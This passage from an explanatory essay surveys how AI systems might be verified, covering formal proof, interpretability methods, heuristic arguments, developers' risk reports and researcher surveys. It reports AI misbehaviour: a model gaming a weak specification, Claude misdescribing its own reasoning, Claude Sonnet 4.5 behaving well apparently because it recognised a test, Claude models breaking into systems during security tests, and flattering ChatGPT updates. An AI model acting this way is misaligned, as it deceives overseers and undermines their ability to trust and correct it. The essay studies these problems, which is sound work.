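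In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc, Max Tegmark and colleagues published *A benchmark for vericoding*, a set of 12,504 such tasks with specifications in three languages. Off-the-shelf language models succeeded on 82 percent of the 3,029 tasks in Dafny, 44 percent of the 2,334 in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27 percent of the 7,141 in Lean. Part of the difference comes from the tools, since Dafny finds many proof steps automatically, while in Lean the model usually has to supply more of them. Adding a description in ordinary English made little difference. On an older and easier test, in which the Dafny program already exists and the model only has to help verify it, the best score had risen from 68 to 96 percent in about a year.

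Those scores are more than a year old and are a poor guide to what today's models can do. AI systems have since produced machine-checked proofs that specialists had failed to find. In November 2026 OpenAI settled how many steps it takes to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. In the standard linear-circuit model, it takes about n × √(log n) operations for n numbers. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Andreas Maier, December 2026) describes the proof, which Lean has checked. Also in November, an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much a quantum computer can save on most random inputs. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people it is named after, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have worked through and understood it.

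Investors are funding work on formal proof. TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs* reports on a company that Barrett helped to found in early 2026. In November, Dina's *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (2026) described a London start-up with $2.2 million for a tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. Tallinn also contributed to LawZero, so he has put money into language models, Scientist AI and formal proof. Whatever he believes about verification, he does not seem to think that backing one tradition means abandoning the other.

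### What cheap proof changes

Proof used to be too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the operating system core that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had cited as an encouraging example, took about 20 person-years, even though seL4 has fewer than 10,000 lines of code. If AI can do most of this work, companies can afford to verify far more of the software that runs banks, hospitals and water systems.

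Making proofs easier to produce also addresses part of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's 1979 criticism of program verification. An AI can write long, tedious proofs for a checker to verify, and can write a new one after every change to the program. But faster proof search does not make the specification of a real system any simpler.

Even a simple specification can go wrong. Suppose a programmer wants the largest number in a list and specifies only that the result must be at least as large as every number in it. A program that always returns 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit integer, meets this specification for every list of such integers. The programmer also has to require that the result be in the list. Dalrymple argued in the ARIA interview that a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests, because the AI has to prove its program correct in every case. This is true, but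 an AI under pressure to succeed may find the gap in a weak specification just as it would in a weak test, and the resulting program will still have a valid proof.

Mathematics is the best case because specialists had already stated their conjectures precisely. To trust the AI's proof, a person has to check that a fairly short formal statement has the intended meaning and uses the usual definitions. Cryptographic software and compilers are nearly as easy to specify. A power grid is harder because the specification has to describe weather, machines and customers, and nobody has an adequate specification for a request such as "give good medical advice". Most of the new funding has gone to the easier cases.

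As proofs become easier to produce, people therefore have to shift their attention to what is being proved. Ammann argues in a 2026 thesis that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of the budget pays for tools to help people examine these, for example by showing them surprising cases that a specification allows. A tool might display the program that always returns 2,147,483,647 and prompt the programmer to say whether they want it. Another part pays social scientists to study how the people affected by a system could have a say in which risks are acceptable.

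AI will probably write many of the models and specifications too. A checker will catch an invalid proof even if the AI that wrote it is untrustworthy, but no checker can detect that a specification omits something people care about. Reviewers may find what is missing, unless the AI writes specifications faster than they can read them or has a reason to hide the omission. Even the researchers most committed to proof therefore need to know how far they can trust a trained network, and Ammann lists among the programme's open questions whether leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

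## Research programmes that study trained networks, and what their experiments found

Researchers can find parts of a trained language model that influence particular behaviours, and can change those behaviours by adjusting the parts. They cannot yet rule out dangerous tendencies by inspecting a model. Most of these researchers come from deep learning, but they disagree about whether studying a network part by part will ever show that it is safe.

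### Christiano's case for prosaic alignment

In November 2016 Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that safety researchers should prepare for what he called "prosaic AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do most of what people can. It would be prosaic if developers built it with familiar methods, such as training larger networks for longer, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Prosaic alignment is the attempt to make such a system do what people want.

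Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10 percent, far less confidence than a committed connectionist would have. He thought this was enough to justify the work, because researchers could start at once and because the work would matter most if powerful AI arrived soon, when it was also most likely to come from existing methods. Waiting to learn more about the eventual design would gain surprisingly little. If the likeliest of several designs has a 25 percent chance of being the one developers use, researchers who bet on it have the same chance of doing useful work, so knowing the design in advance would make them at most four times as productive.

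Christiano admitted that nobody had a method ready to use. Reinforcement learning can train a system to pursue anything a computer can measure, such as a company's profits, but nobody knew how to measure what people really want. Some researchers at MIRI thought the problem was probably insoluble without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it was hard to be confident in this claim because it covered every solution anyone might think of. Strong evidence for it would still be valuable, because it might persuade AI researchers to look for another approach.

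Christiano wanted to verify a training method. Ideally, researchers would have an argument that the method would work however the unknown details turned out, and they would test that argument by looking for a design on which the method failed.

Other researchers also started from existing methods. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah, Christiano and colleagues (2016) listed five practical problems, with examples such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its objective covers only the dirt. Even MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk on the institute's 2016 agenda, starts from the premise that future AGI may plausibly share many qualities with present-day machine learning. People could therefore decide to study trained networks without having much faith in them.

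### Olah's features and circuits

Christiano's argument left open whether people could understand these networks, but Chris Olah thought they could. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI claimed that an image-recognition network contains features people can recognise, such as curves and wheels, and that the connections between them form circuits people can understand. In one circuit, a car detector becomes active when wheel detectors respond below it and it also receives other visual evidence of a car. Members of the group later tested their understanding of curve detectors by setting the connection strengths by hand, without training, and confirming that the resulting units detected curves.

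This approach verifies a model by inspecting it, and at its most ambitious it would cover everything the model can do. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Olah and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, explained that if researchers could list every feature in a model, they could look for any that represent deliberate deception. No number of tests can establish that a model never deceives people on purpose. A list of features could support that claim, but only if it were complete, because a missing feature might be the dangerous one.

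Language models were harder to interpret than image networks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that most neurons in these models responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. He and his colleagues called the cause superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across many neurons.

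### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to separate these patterns. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but represents three concepts, each with its own direction:

- Dallas: (1, 0)
- Music: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Medicine: (−0.5, −0.87)

If a text activates the Dallas concept at a strength of 2, the activity of the two neurons is (2, 0). The autoencoder processes this as follows:

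1. For each concept, it multiplies the activity of each neuron by the matching number in the concept's direction and adds the results. Dallas scores 2, while music and medicine each score −1.
2. It replaces negative scores with 0, leaving 2, 0 and 0. These are the strengths of the features.
3. It multiplies each strength by the feature's direction and adds the results, which gives 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), the original activity.

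Nobody supplies the directions. Training finds them by reducing

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

where x is the real activity and x̂ is the rebuilt version. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activity. The second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two.

The method works best when few concepts are active at once. If Dallas and music are both active at strength 2, the activity is (1, 1.74), and the autoencoder in this example assigns each concept a strength of only 1.

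Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, or have another language model do so. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists the first large demonstration, an October 2023 study of a single-layer transformer. The study split 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for Hebrew text and legal language. The company's researchers later found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Changing a feature's strength and observing the effect gives better evidence of what the feature does than a plausible name. When the researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model started mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

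The list of features is still far from complete. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction of its activity in place of the original. GPT-4 then performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the activity that the autoencoder failed to capture evidently contributed a good deal to GPT-4's performance.

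### How circuit tracing links features

Features show which concepts are active, but not how a model gets from one to the next. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing to find these steps. Its researchers built a replacement model, in which readable features stand in for much of the network's own computation. For a particular prompt, they held the attention weights fixed and calculated how much each feature contributed to later ones:

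contribution = strength of the earlier feature × strength of the connection

The researchers gave the model a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Using invented numbers, if the Dallas feature has a strength of 4 and its connection to the Texas feature has a strength of 0.5, it contributes 2 to the Texas feature's input. If the word "state" contributes another 1, Dallas supplies two thirds of that input. The Texas feature then combines with a feature for "capital" to make "Austin" a more likely answer. When the researchers tested this by replacing the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

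Circuit tracing can also reveal that a model's account of its own reasoning is wrong. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. MYCIN's explanations did not have this problem. Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that circuit tracing gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

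Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied how signs of harmful intent affect a model's answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions they gave it. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. They found that features for detecting harm interacted with a refusal feature and reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93 percent.

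This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour. But the questions were artificially simple, and the researchers asked readers to treat the work as preliminary. The model's accuracy of 48.1 percent is also about what guessing would produce, so it may have lost track of the right answer on many questions instead of deliberately choosing the wrong one.

### Amodei's brain scan

Amodei wants to use such methods to give every advanced model the equivalent of an MRI scan, which would very likely find a wide range of problems, including a tendency to deceive people or seek power. Developers would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again. He thought interpretability would probably reach this point within five to ten years, and said Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

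For Amodei, then, verification is a diagnosis with a known error rate. Suppose 10 percent of models have a dangerous tendency, and a scan detects 95 percent of those while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the others. The probability that a model with a clean scan is dangerous is

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.6 percent

Nobody knows how often scans detect real problems. Researchers can estimate this only by planting problems in models, and a model that developed a problem on its own may look different. If developers keep retraining a model until the scan is clean, they may also end up with a problem that the scan cannot detect.

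Amodei described an exercise in which one team planted a hidden flaw in a model and four other teams tried to find it. Three of the four succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The fourth could only send the model prompts. The successful teams could also search the training data, so the result does not show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

Neither Olah nor Amodei assumes that the overall problem of AI safety is easy. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Evan Hubinger, 2025) reproduces a graph by Olah in which its possible difficulty ranges from trivial to impossible.

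### Sparse autoencoders compared with simple probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once had similar hopes for sparse autoencoders. In an early progress update, the team named scaling them to larger models as one of its two main goals. By March 2025 it had tested them on a practical safety task and made further basic research on them a low priority.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared autoencoder features with a much simpler method, a linear probe, for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Some of the prompts contained a jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards. A probe multiplies each number in a layer's activity by a weight, adds the results, and flags harmful intent if the total exceeds a threshold. Researchers set the weights from labelled examples and do not need to know what any of the numbers mean.

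The team trained both kinds of detector on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. The probe was almost perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A detector using a single feature could not fit the training examples, and one using about 20 features fitted them well but did distinctly worse than the probe on new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap. The team had expected the features to do better than the probe, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on an accidental clue, as the network in the tank story did with the weather.

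The team also trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity, and this probe did worse on new jailbreaks too. So the autoencoder had discarded some of the information the task required.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues including Max Tegmark (2025) found much the same over a wider range of tasks. They used 113 labelled datasets and made the tasks harder in four ways, for example by providing few examples or mislabelling some of them. On average, ordinary probes did better under all four conditions. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that promising results repeatedly disappeared when they tried harder to find a good simple method for comparison.

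These experiments weaken the case for using autoencoders as detectors. But an autoencoder's list of features might still help researchers find a dangerous tendency that nobody had thought of, which a probe would not, because a probe can detect only what people have already labelled.

In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would stop trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and work directly on safety problems, measuring its progress on tasks with clear results. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cited a study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. According to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, the model had a misalignment rate of 0 percent in one evaluation, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers identified and suppressed a pattern of activity associated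 with tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This simple intervention worked better than more complicated ones.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision* objected that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their discoveries would be useful, so researchers who demand a practical payoff in advance may miss the most important discoveries. That is a fair warning about basic science, but companies that release new models every few months also need methods that work now.

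DeepMind's researchers had worked on autoencoders for years, but they changed course because of their own experiments. That is easier to explain if technical facts drive researchers' views than if allegiance does.

### Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticism

In May 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the science writer Laura Hiscott published *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. Hendrycks criticises mechanistic interpretability from within the connectionist tradition, since he comes from deep learning and co-invented a mathematical function used in many language models.

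Hendrycks and Hiscott based their argument partly on the complexity of large models. Such a model can take up a terabyte of storage, and they doubted that anyone could compress an explanation of it into something a person could grasp. Meteorologists predict storms by studying pressure and temperature rather than individual molecules, and they wanted AI researchers to look for similar large-scale patterns in a network's activity. Hendrycks had helped to develop one such approach, called representation engineering.

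Hendrycks and Hiscott also pointed to the field's past results. In one of their examples, DeepMind's researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. The researchers identified parts of the model that seemed to pick out the correct letter, but their explanation held up only partly when they replaced the letters A to D with random ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cited DeepMind's disappointment with autoencoders.

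One possible reply is that looking only at outputs is worse. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues this using an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users extravagantly and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI had tested the update, but learned of the problem from users after release. Goodfire is an interpretability company, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. The example is a good reason to look inside models, but it does not answer Hendrycks and Hiscott's main complaint, because representation engineering looks inside them too.

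Amodei gives a better answer in his essay. He thinks each advance lets researchers diagnose more problems, so their work can be useful before they can explain the whole model. Goel and colleagues, for instance, traced one behaviour largely to one feature without explaining the rest of the network. Partial explanations can help researchers repair or investigate a model, but they are much weaker evidence that nothing else is wrong with it. Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticism is therefore a stronger objection to Olah's hope of a complete list than to everyday uses of interpretability.

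### New evidence in 2026

Cammarata, who worked with Olah on the research that made superposition well known and is now at Goodfire, challenged the idea that networks are too tangled to understand. According to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), he examined the open model Qwen3-32B and found that about 90 percent of its neurons seemed to have one main function, while only 2 to 4 percent looked like arbitrary mixtures. He attributed much of the apparent tangle to poor tools and to neurons that have a main function but also perform related ones.

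If he is right, researchers may often be able to study neurons directly, without an autoencoder. But Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million such neurons, so if even 10 percent lacked one main job, that would be 160,000 neurons. Knowing what every neuron does would also not show how they work together, just as reading each of Cyc's axioms does not show whether they are consistent. Africa calls the finding a working hypothesis. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took particular interest in Cammarata's work.

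In 2026, Anthropic's researchers introduced another method, the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in the middle of a model into words. For each number in a middle layer, they measure how a very slight increase would change the scores of all the possible output words. These measurements form a table called a Jacobian. Averaging the tables from many different pieces of text gives a general translation from that layer's activity to words. In the Dallas example, the lens might show "Texas" even though the model writes only "Austin".

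Some pieces of text give very noisy tables, which distort the average. To reduce this problem, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sorted the activity into groups, calculated a table for each group, and gave little or no weight to groups that produced poor readings. In their tests, the new version showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. A method that translates activity into words may still miss concepts the model has no word for.

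Some of the clearest progress of 2026 came from changing models without first explaining them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten known failures, including deception and excessive flattery. An agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, measured the result and tried again. The best methods significantly reduced the targeted failures, and also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same tests, but their methods did worse than the agents'.

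The experiment depended on public tests that could score each attempt. Hidden deception by a very capable model is a harder problem because nobody has a trustworthy score for it.

### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded in 2021, is looking for a method between proof and testing. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, studies heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by assuming that its parts are unrelated until someone points out a connection.

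Suppose a model leaks a password only if 20 internal conditions all hold at once, and each condition holds for half of all inputs. The three approaches give very different answers:

| Approach | Conclusion about the leak rate |
|---|---|
| Proof using only these facts | At most 50 percent |
| 10,000 random tests without a leak | Probably below 0.03 percent |
| Heuristic argument | About one in a million |

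Suppose 20 conditions each have a probability of ½. A proof has to allow for all 20 always holding together. A heuristic argument is based on the assumption that they are unrelated, which gives a probability of (½)²⁰, or about one in a million, that they all hold. If someone then shows that two of the conditions always occur together, the estimate doubles.

A heuristic argument's estimate can be badly wrong if the conditions are connected in a way nobody has noticed. Someone who wanted the model approved could also mention only the connections that lower the estimate. But heuristic arguments avoid the problem that weakened Gross and colleagues' compact proofs, which had to treat small unexplained errors as if they all pushed in the worst direction.

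ARC's methods are still at an early stage. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate the probability of outputs so rare that random sampling would almost never produce them, using transformers with at most four layers. One method fitted a probability distribution to the model's output scores and extrapolated from it. Another searched for inputs that caused the rare output, then corrected the estimate for the bias this search introduced. Both were more accurate than ordinary sampling, and searching for inputs was the most accurate. On this task, improved testing therefore worked better than reasoning from the model's activity.

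### How much assurance developers had in late 2026

A model that behaves well in tests may have learned only to behave well in similar situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic looked for training that carries over to different situations. They measured older Claude models' misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on one such test to about zero, even though the test put the model itself in the dilemma. It also helped to train models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and on stories of AIs behaving well.

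Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is less encouraging than Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training carry over in particular experiments, but the two are compatible because Lindsey was describing what often happens. A developer who wants to rely on training still has to know in advance which kind will carry over, and Lindsey lists understanding this among his team's aims.

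He also explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding networks because other needs were more urgent than a complete list of features. Newer models can do harder tasks without writing out their reasoning, so people may catch fewer problems by reading it. Claude models had also broken into real computer systems during security tests, and investigators needed to know why. The change makes Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027 look ambitious.

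Anthropic's safety case in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks the claim that catastrophic harm from misalignment is unlikely into eight smaller claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have a severe, unknown form of misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. The evidence for the second claim includes experience with earlier models, experiments in which people deliberately trained models badly, and an assessment of the current models' alignment.

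Together, these arguments make a strong case only if they don't share a weakness. If several of them depend on the model not recognising tests, they could all fail together. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Anthropic's overall risk rating has risen slightly. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk from models deployed in summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026, the company raised its rating for misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

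METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

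The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Their reasoning implies that the assurance is temporary. If a model is safe mainly because it is not capable enough to do great harm, its developers will need a different argument for a more capable one.

### Whether reading a network is symbolic explanation

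Someone could write the Dallas circuit as two rules:

- If the text mentions Dallas and asks about a state, activate Texas.
- If Texas is active and the question is about a capital, favour Austin.

These would fit in an expert system. On this view, interpretability researchers are recovering symbols from networks, much as researchers in the 1990s extracted rules from them. Olah wants people to be able to inspect trained networks as Newell and Simon inspected programs. The philosopher David Chalmers went further in a 2025 paper, which proposed recording an AI system's thoughts as propositions that it believes or wants to be true. *Other interpretability*, a catalogue of research in the field, lists "propositional" frameworks among its alternative approaches. Chalmers had defended neural networks against Fodor and Pylyshyn in 1990, so a person can want to explain a network in propositions without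 thinking that it must be built from them.

The opposite answer is that the words are only labels. The network does not use the name "Texas", so renaming the feature would not change how the network behaves. A feature can be weakly or strongly active, whereas a condition in a simple rule either holds or does not. Nobody wrote the circuit, and the researchers discovered it by experiment, as a biologist would. This view is close to Smolensky's account of intuition.

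Gao and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4 favours Smolensky's view so far. If named features captured everything important, replacing the network's activity with those features would have reduced its performance only slightly, but it reduced performance as much as removing nine tenths of the training computation would. Better tools could shrink that loss, and Cammarata's findings give some reason to expect this. For now, interpretability researchers have adopted symbolic AI's standard of explanation but not its way of building systems. Their work also doesn't depend on Newell and Simon's forecast that intelligence requires symbols.

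Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes "activation oracles", language models that researchers train to answer questions in ordinary English about a model's internal activity. Like some other newer methods, they do not depend on a fixed list of named features. Their answers are easy to read, but a trained network produces them, so that network needs checking too.

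## Surveys and citation studies: do beliefs about methods and about safety go together?

Researchers who think AI needs explicit linguistic structure tend to doubt that language models can understand language. There is much less evidence that they worry more about catastrophe or are less confident that anyone can verify a neural network. The largest surveys covered methods but barely covered verification, and surveys of safety specialists did not record whether respondents came from the symbolic or connectionist tradition.

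### The 2022 survey of language researchers

The best early test comes from natural language processing (NLP), where researchers once wrote grammars by hand and now mostly train networks. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the field in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. It analysed the answers of 327 people who had recently co-authored at least two papers in the main NLP venues, about 5 percent of those who qualified. Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement, then predicted how many of their colleagues would agree.

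| Statement (shortened) | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve any important problem in NLP | 17% |
| Some important problems will require explicit representations of linguistic structure | 50% |
| Some important problems will require strong built-in assumptions designed by experts, such as symbolic systems | 51% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% |
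| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% |

On average, respondents predicted that 47 percent would agree with the statement about scaling, nearly three times the real figure and their largest error in the survey. They also underestimated support for linguistic structure. Even specialists misjudged what their colleagues believed, perhaps because the enthusiasts for scaling were louder. This is a reason to be careful about inferring a tradition's views from its most famous members.

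The sample has biases. About 37 percent of respondents heard about the survey on Twitter, and 58 percent were from the United States, compared with 35 percent of members of the field's main professional association.

None of these statements measures allegiance directly. The belief that linguistic structure is necessary is a forecast about methods, and someone who has spent an entire career training networks could hold it. Michael and colleagues recorded people's employers, seniority and subfields, but did not ask which tradition they had trained in.

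### How closely the opinions were linked

Michael and colleagues measured the links between opinions with Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if two statements put people in exactly the same order, from least to most agreement, and −1 if the orders are exactly opposite. Suppose five researchers respond as follows, where 1 is the least agreement and 5 the most:

| Researcher | Rank on "structure is necessary" | Rank on "too much focus on scale" | Difference squared |
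|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chloe | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Dev | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Eva | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 14. For n people with no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 84/120 = 0.3

This is a loose connection. Dev is surer than Chloe that structure is necessary but much less bothered by the focus on scale. (A real survey has many ties, which require a slightly different calculation.)

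In the survey, the correlation between these two statements was +0.34. The correlation between the belief that linguistic structure is necessary and the belief that language models can understand language was −0.38, and about half of the respondents held each belief. If everyone had answered yes or no, a correlation of −0.38 would mean that about 31 percent of the people who thought structure necessary also thought language models could understand language, compared with 69 percent of everyone else. That is a large difference, but about three in ten people in each group would still be exceptions.

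The link between beliefs about methods and beliefs about danger, which matters most here, was weaker. Michael and colleagues list the 20 strongest correlations between statements from different parts of the survey, and the smallest is 0.28. The statement about catastrophe is not on the list, so its correlation with belief in the need for structure, or with faith in scaling, can be no stronger than about 0.28 and could be close to zero.

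### Scaling maximalism and deep learning pessimism

Michael and colleagues also looked for larger groups of opinions with principal component analysis. This method gives each person a score by multiplying each of their answers by a weight and adding the results. It picks the weights that make people's scores differ as much as possible, then looks for another set of weights whose scores are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on. The three components that explained the most variation were these:

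| Component | Share of variation | Main opinions that go together |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalism | 11.7% | Language models can understand language; there isn't too much focus on scale; linguistic structure isn't necessary |
| Concern about fast progress | 5.5% | AGI should be a priority; recent work is a step towards it; revolutionary change is plausible |
| Deep learning pessimism | 5.2% | Most research on explaining and interpreting models is on the wrong track; most NLP research is scientifically dubious; catastrophe is plausible |

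Of the views in the survey, deep learning pessimism comes closest to combining the beliefs that networks are hard to understand and that they are dangerous. But the need for linguistic structure is not among its five most heavily weighted answers, so these pessimists do not necessarily sympathize with symbolic AI.

A high score on the combination doesn't show that a person is afraid of AI. The two statements about explaining and interpreting models have weights of 0.33 and 0.32, the one about dubious research 0.28, and the one about catastrophe 0.25. If full agreement counts as 1 and no opinion as 0, someone who fully agrees with the first three and has no opinion on catastrophe gets 0.93 from these statements, while someone who fears catastrophe but has no opinion on the rest gets only 0.25.

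The wording is also ambiguous. A person might say that interpretability research is on the wrong track because they think networks can't be understood, or because they think researchers are trying to understand them in the wrong way. Dan Hendrycks, who wants to replace mechanistic interpretability with another way of looking inside networks, could agree with the statement for the second reason. One respondent asked whether "on the wrong track" meant asking the wrong question or finding the wrong solution.

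Michael and colleagues warn that "individuals cannot be cleanly split into these camps." They needed 34 components to account for 80 percent of the variation. They also suspect that some people agreed or disagreed with a statement partly because they associated it with a camp they liked or disliked. If so, allegiance might influence people's survey answers more than how they would judge a real system.

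### The AAAI survey

A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025), came closer to the subject of verification. It had 475 respondents, two thirds of them from universities, and slightly over 55 percent chose to answer the questions about reasoning. Of these, 61.8 percent thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what is needed for human-level reasoning, and 71.7 percent rated explainability and verifiability as very important (6 or 7 out of 7).

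It is tempting to conclude that people who favour symbolic methods care more about verifiability. The chapter on reasoning gives only the two separate totals, however, and does not say how many people gave both answers. If the same people answered both questions, the totals fit very different patterns. This table shows what share of each group could have rated explainability and verifiability as very important:

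| Symbolic share needed | Strongest link | No link | Strongest reverse link |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least half | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Less than half | 26% | 72% | 100% |

Anyone with the original responses could settle this in a few minutes.

The totals do show that at least 24 percent of respondents expected symbolic techniques to supply half or more of human-level reasoning but did not think a process needs guaranteed correctness to count as reasoning. Only 37.4 percent set that requirement. AAAI's panel took this low figure as a sign that the field should do more to publicise the successes of formal reasoning. But people often reason without guarantees, so a respondent could value formal proof highly and still not make it part of the definition of reasoning.

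Respondents also did not treat neural networks and understandable models as rivals. Asked how to make AI more trustworthy, 77 percent rated research on new neural network architectures as important, and 61 percent rated using understandable models instead of neural networks as important, so at least 38 percent must have rated both as important. When AAAI asked about the biggest obstacle to evaluating AI systems, 40 percent chose the lack of suitable methods and 26 percent chose the black-box nature of the systems.

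The survey became famous for a different result. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing* reports that 76 percent of respondents thought adding computing power and data to current models was unlikely to lead to AGI. Stuart Russell, who contributed to the report, said the huge investments in scaling had always seemed misplaced to him without a comparable effort to understand what was going on. His remark combines a forecast about scaling with a call for understanding, but the 76 percent figure covers only the forecast. Russell also co-chaired the chapter on ethics and safety, which raises the question of whether formally verifying that a system is safe is "hopeless in the age of neural networks". The published survey results do not include an answer to that question.

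### Where safety specialists disagree

Between December 2024 and early 2025, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (*Expert Survey*, 2025) invited 515 specialists in AI reliability and security to rate 105 areas of research, and 53 took part. Respondents rated areas from 1 to 5 on importance (whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm) and tractability (whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress). The last column below shows the variance, which is higher when respondents disagree more.

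| Research area | People | Importance | Tractability | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable AI architectures, including guaranteed safe AI | 12 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 2.80 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 6–7 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 2.56 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 11 | 3.82 | 3.09 | At most 1.81 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 0.47 |
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 16 | 4.38 | 4.25 | 0.29 |

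Specialists in the survey disagreed most about the two areas at the top, which correspond to the two most ambitious hopes for verification, one based on proof and the other on inspecting every part of a network. They agreed much more about testing and monitoring.

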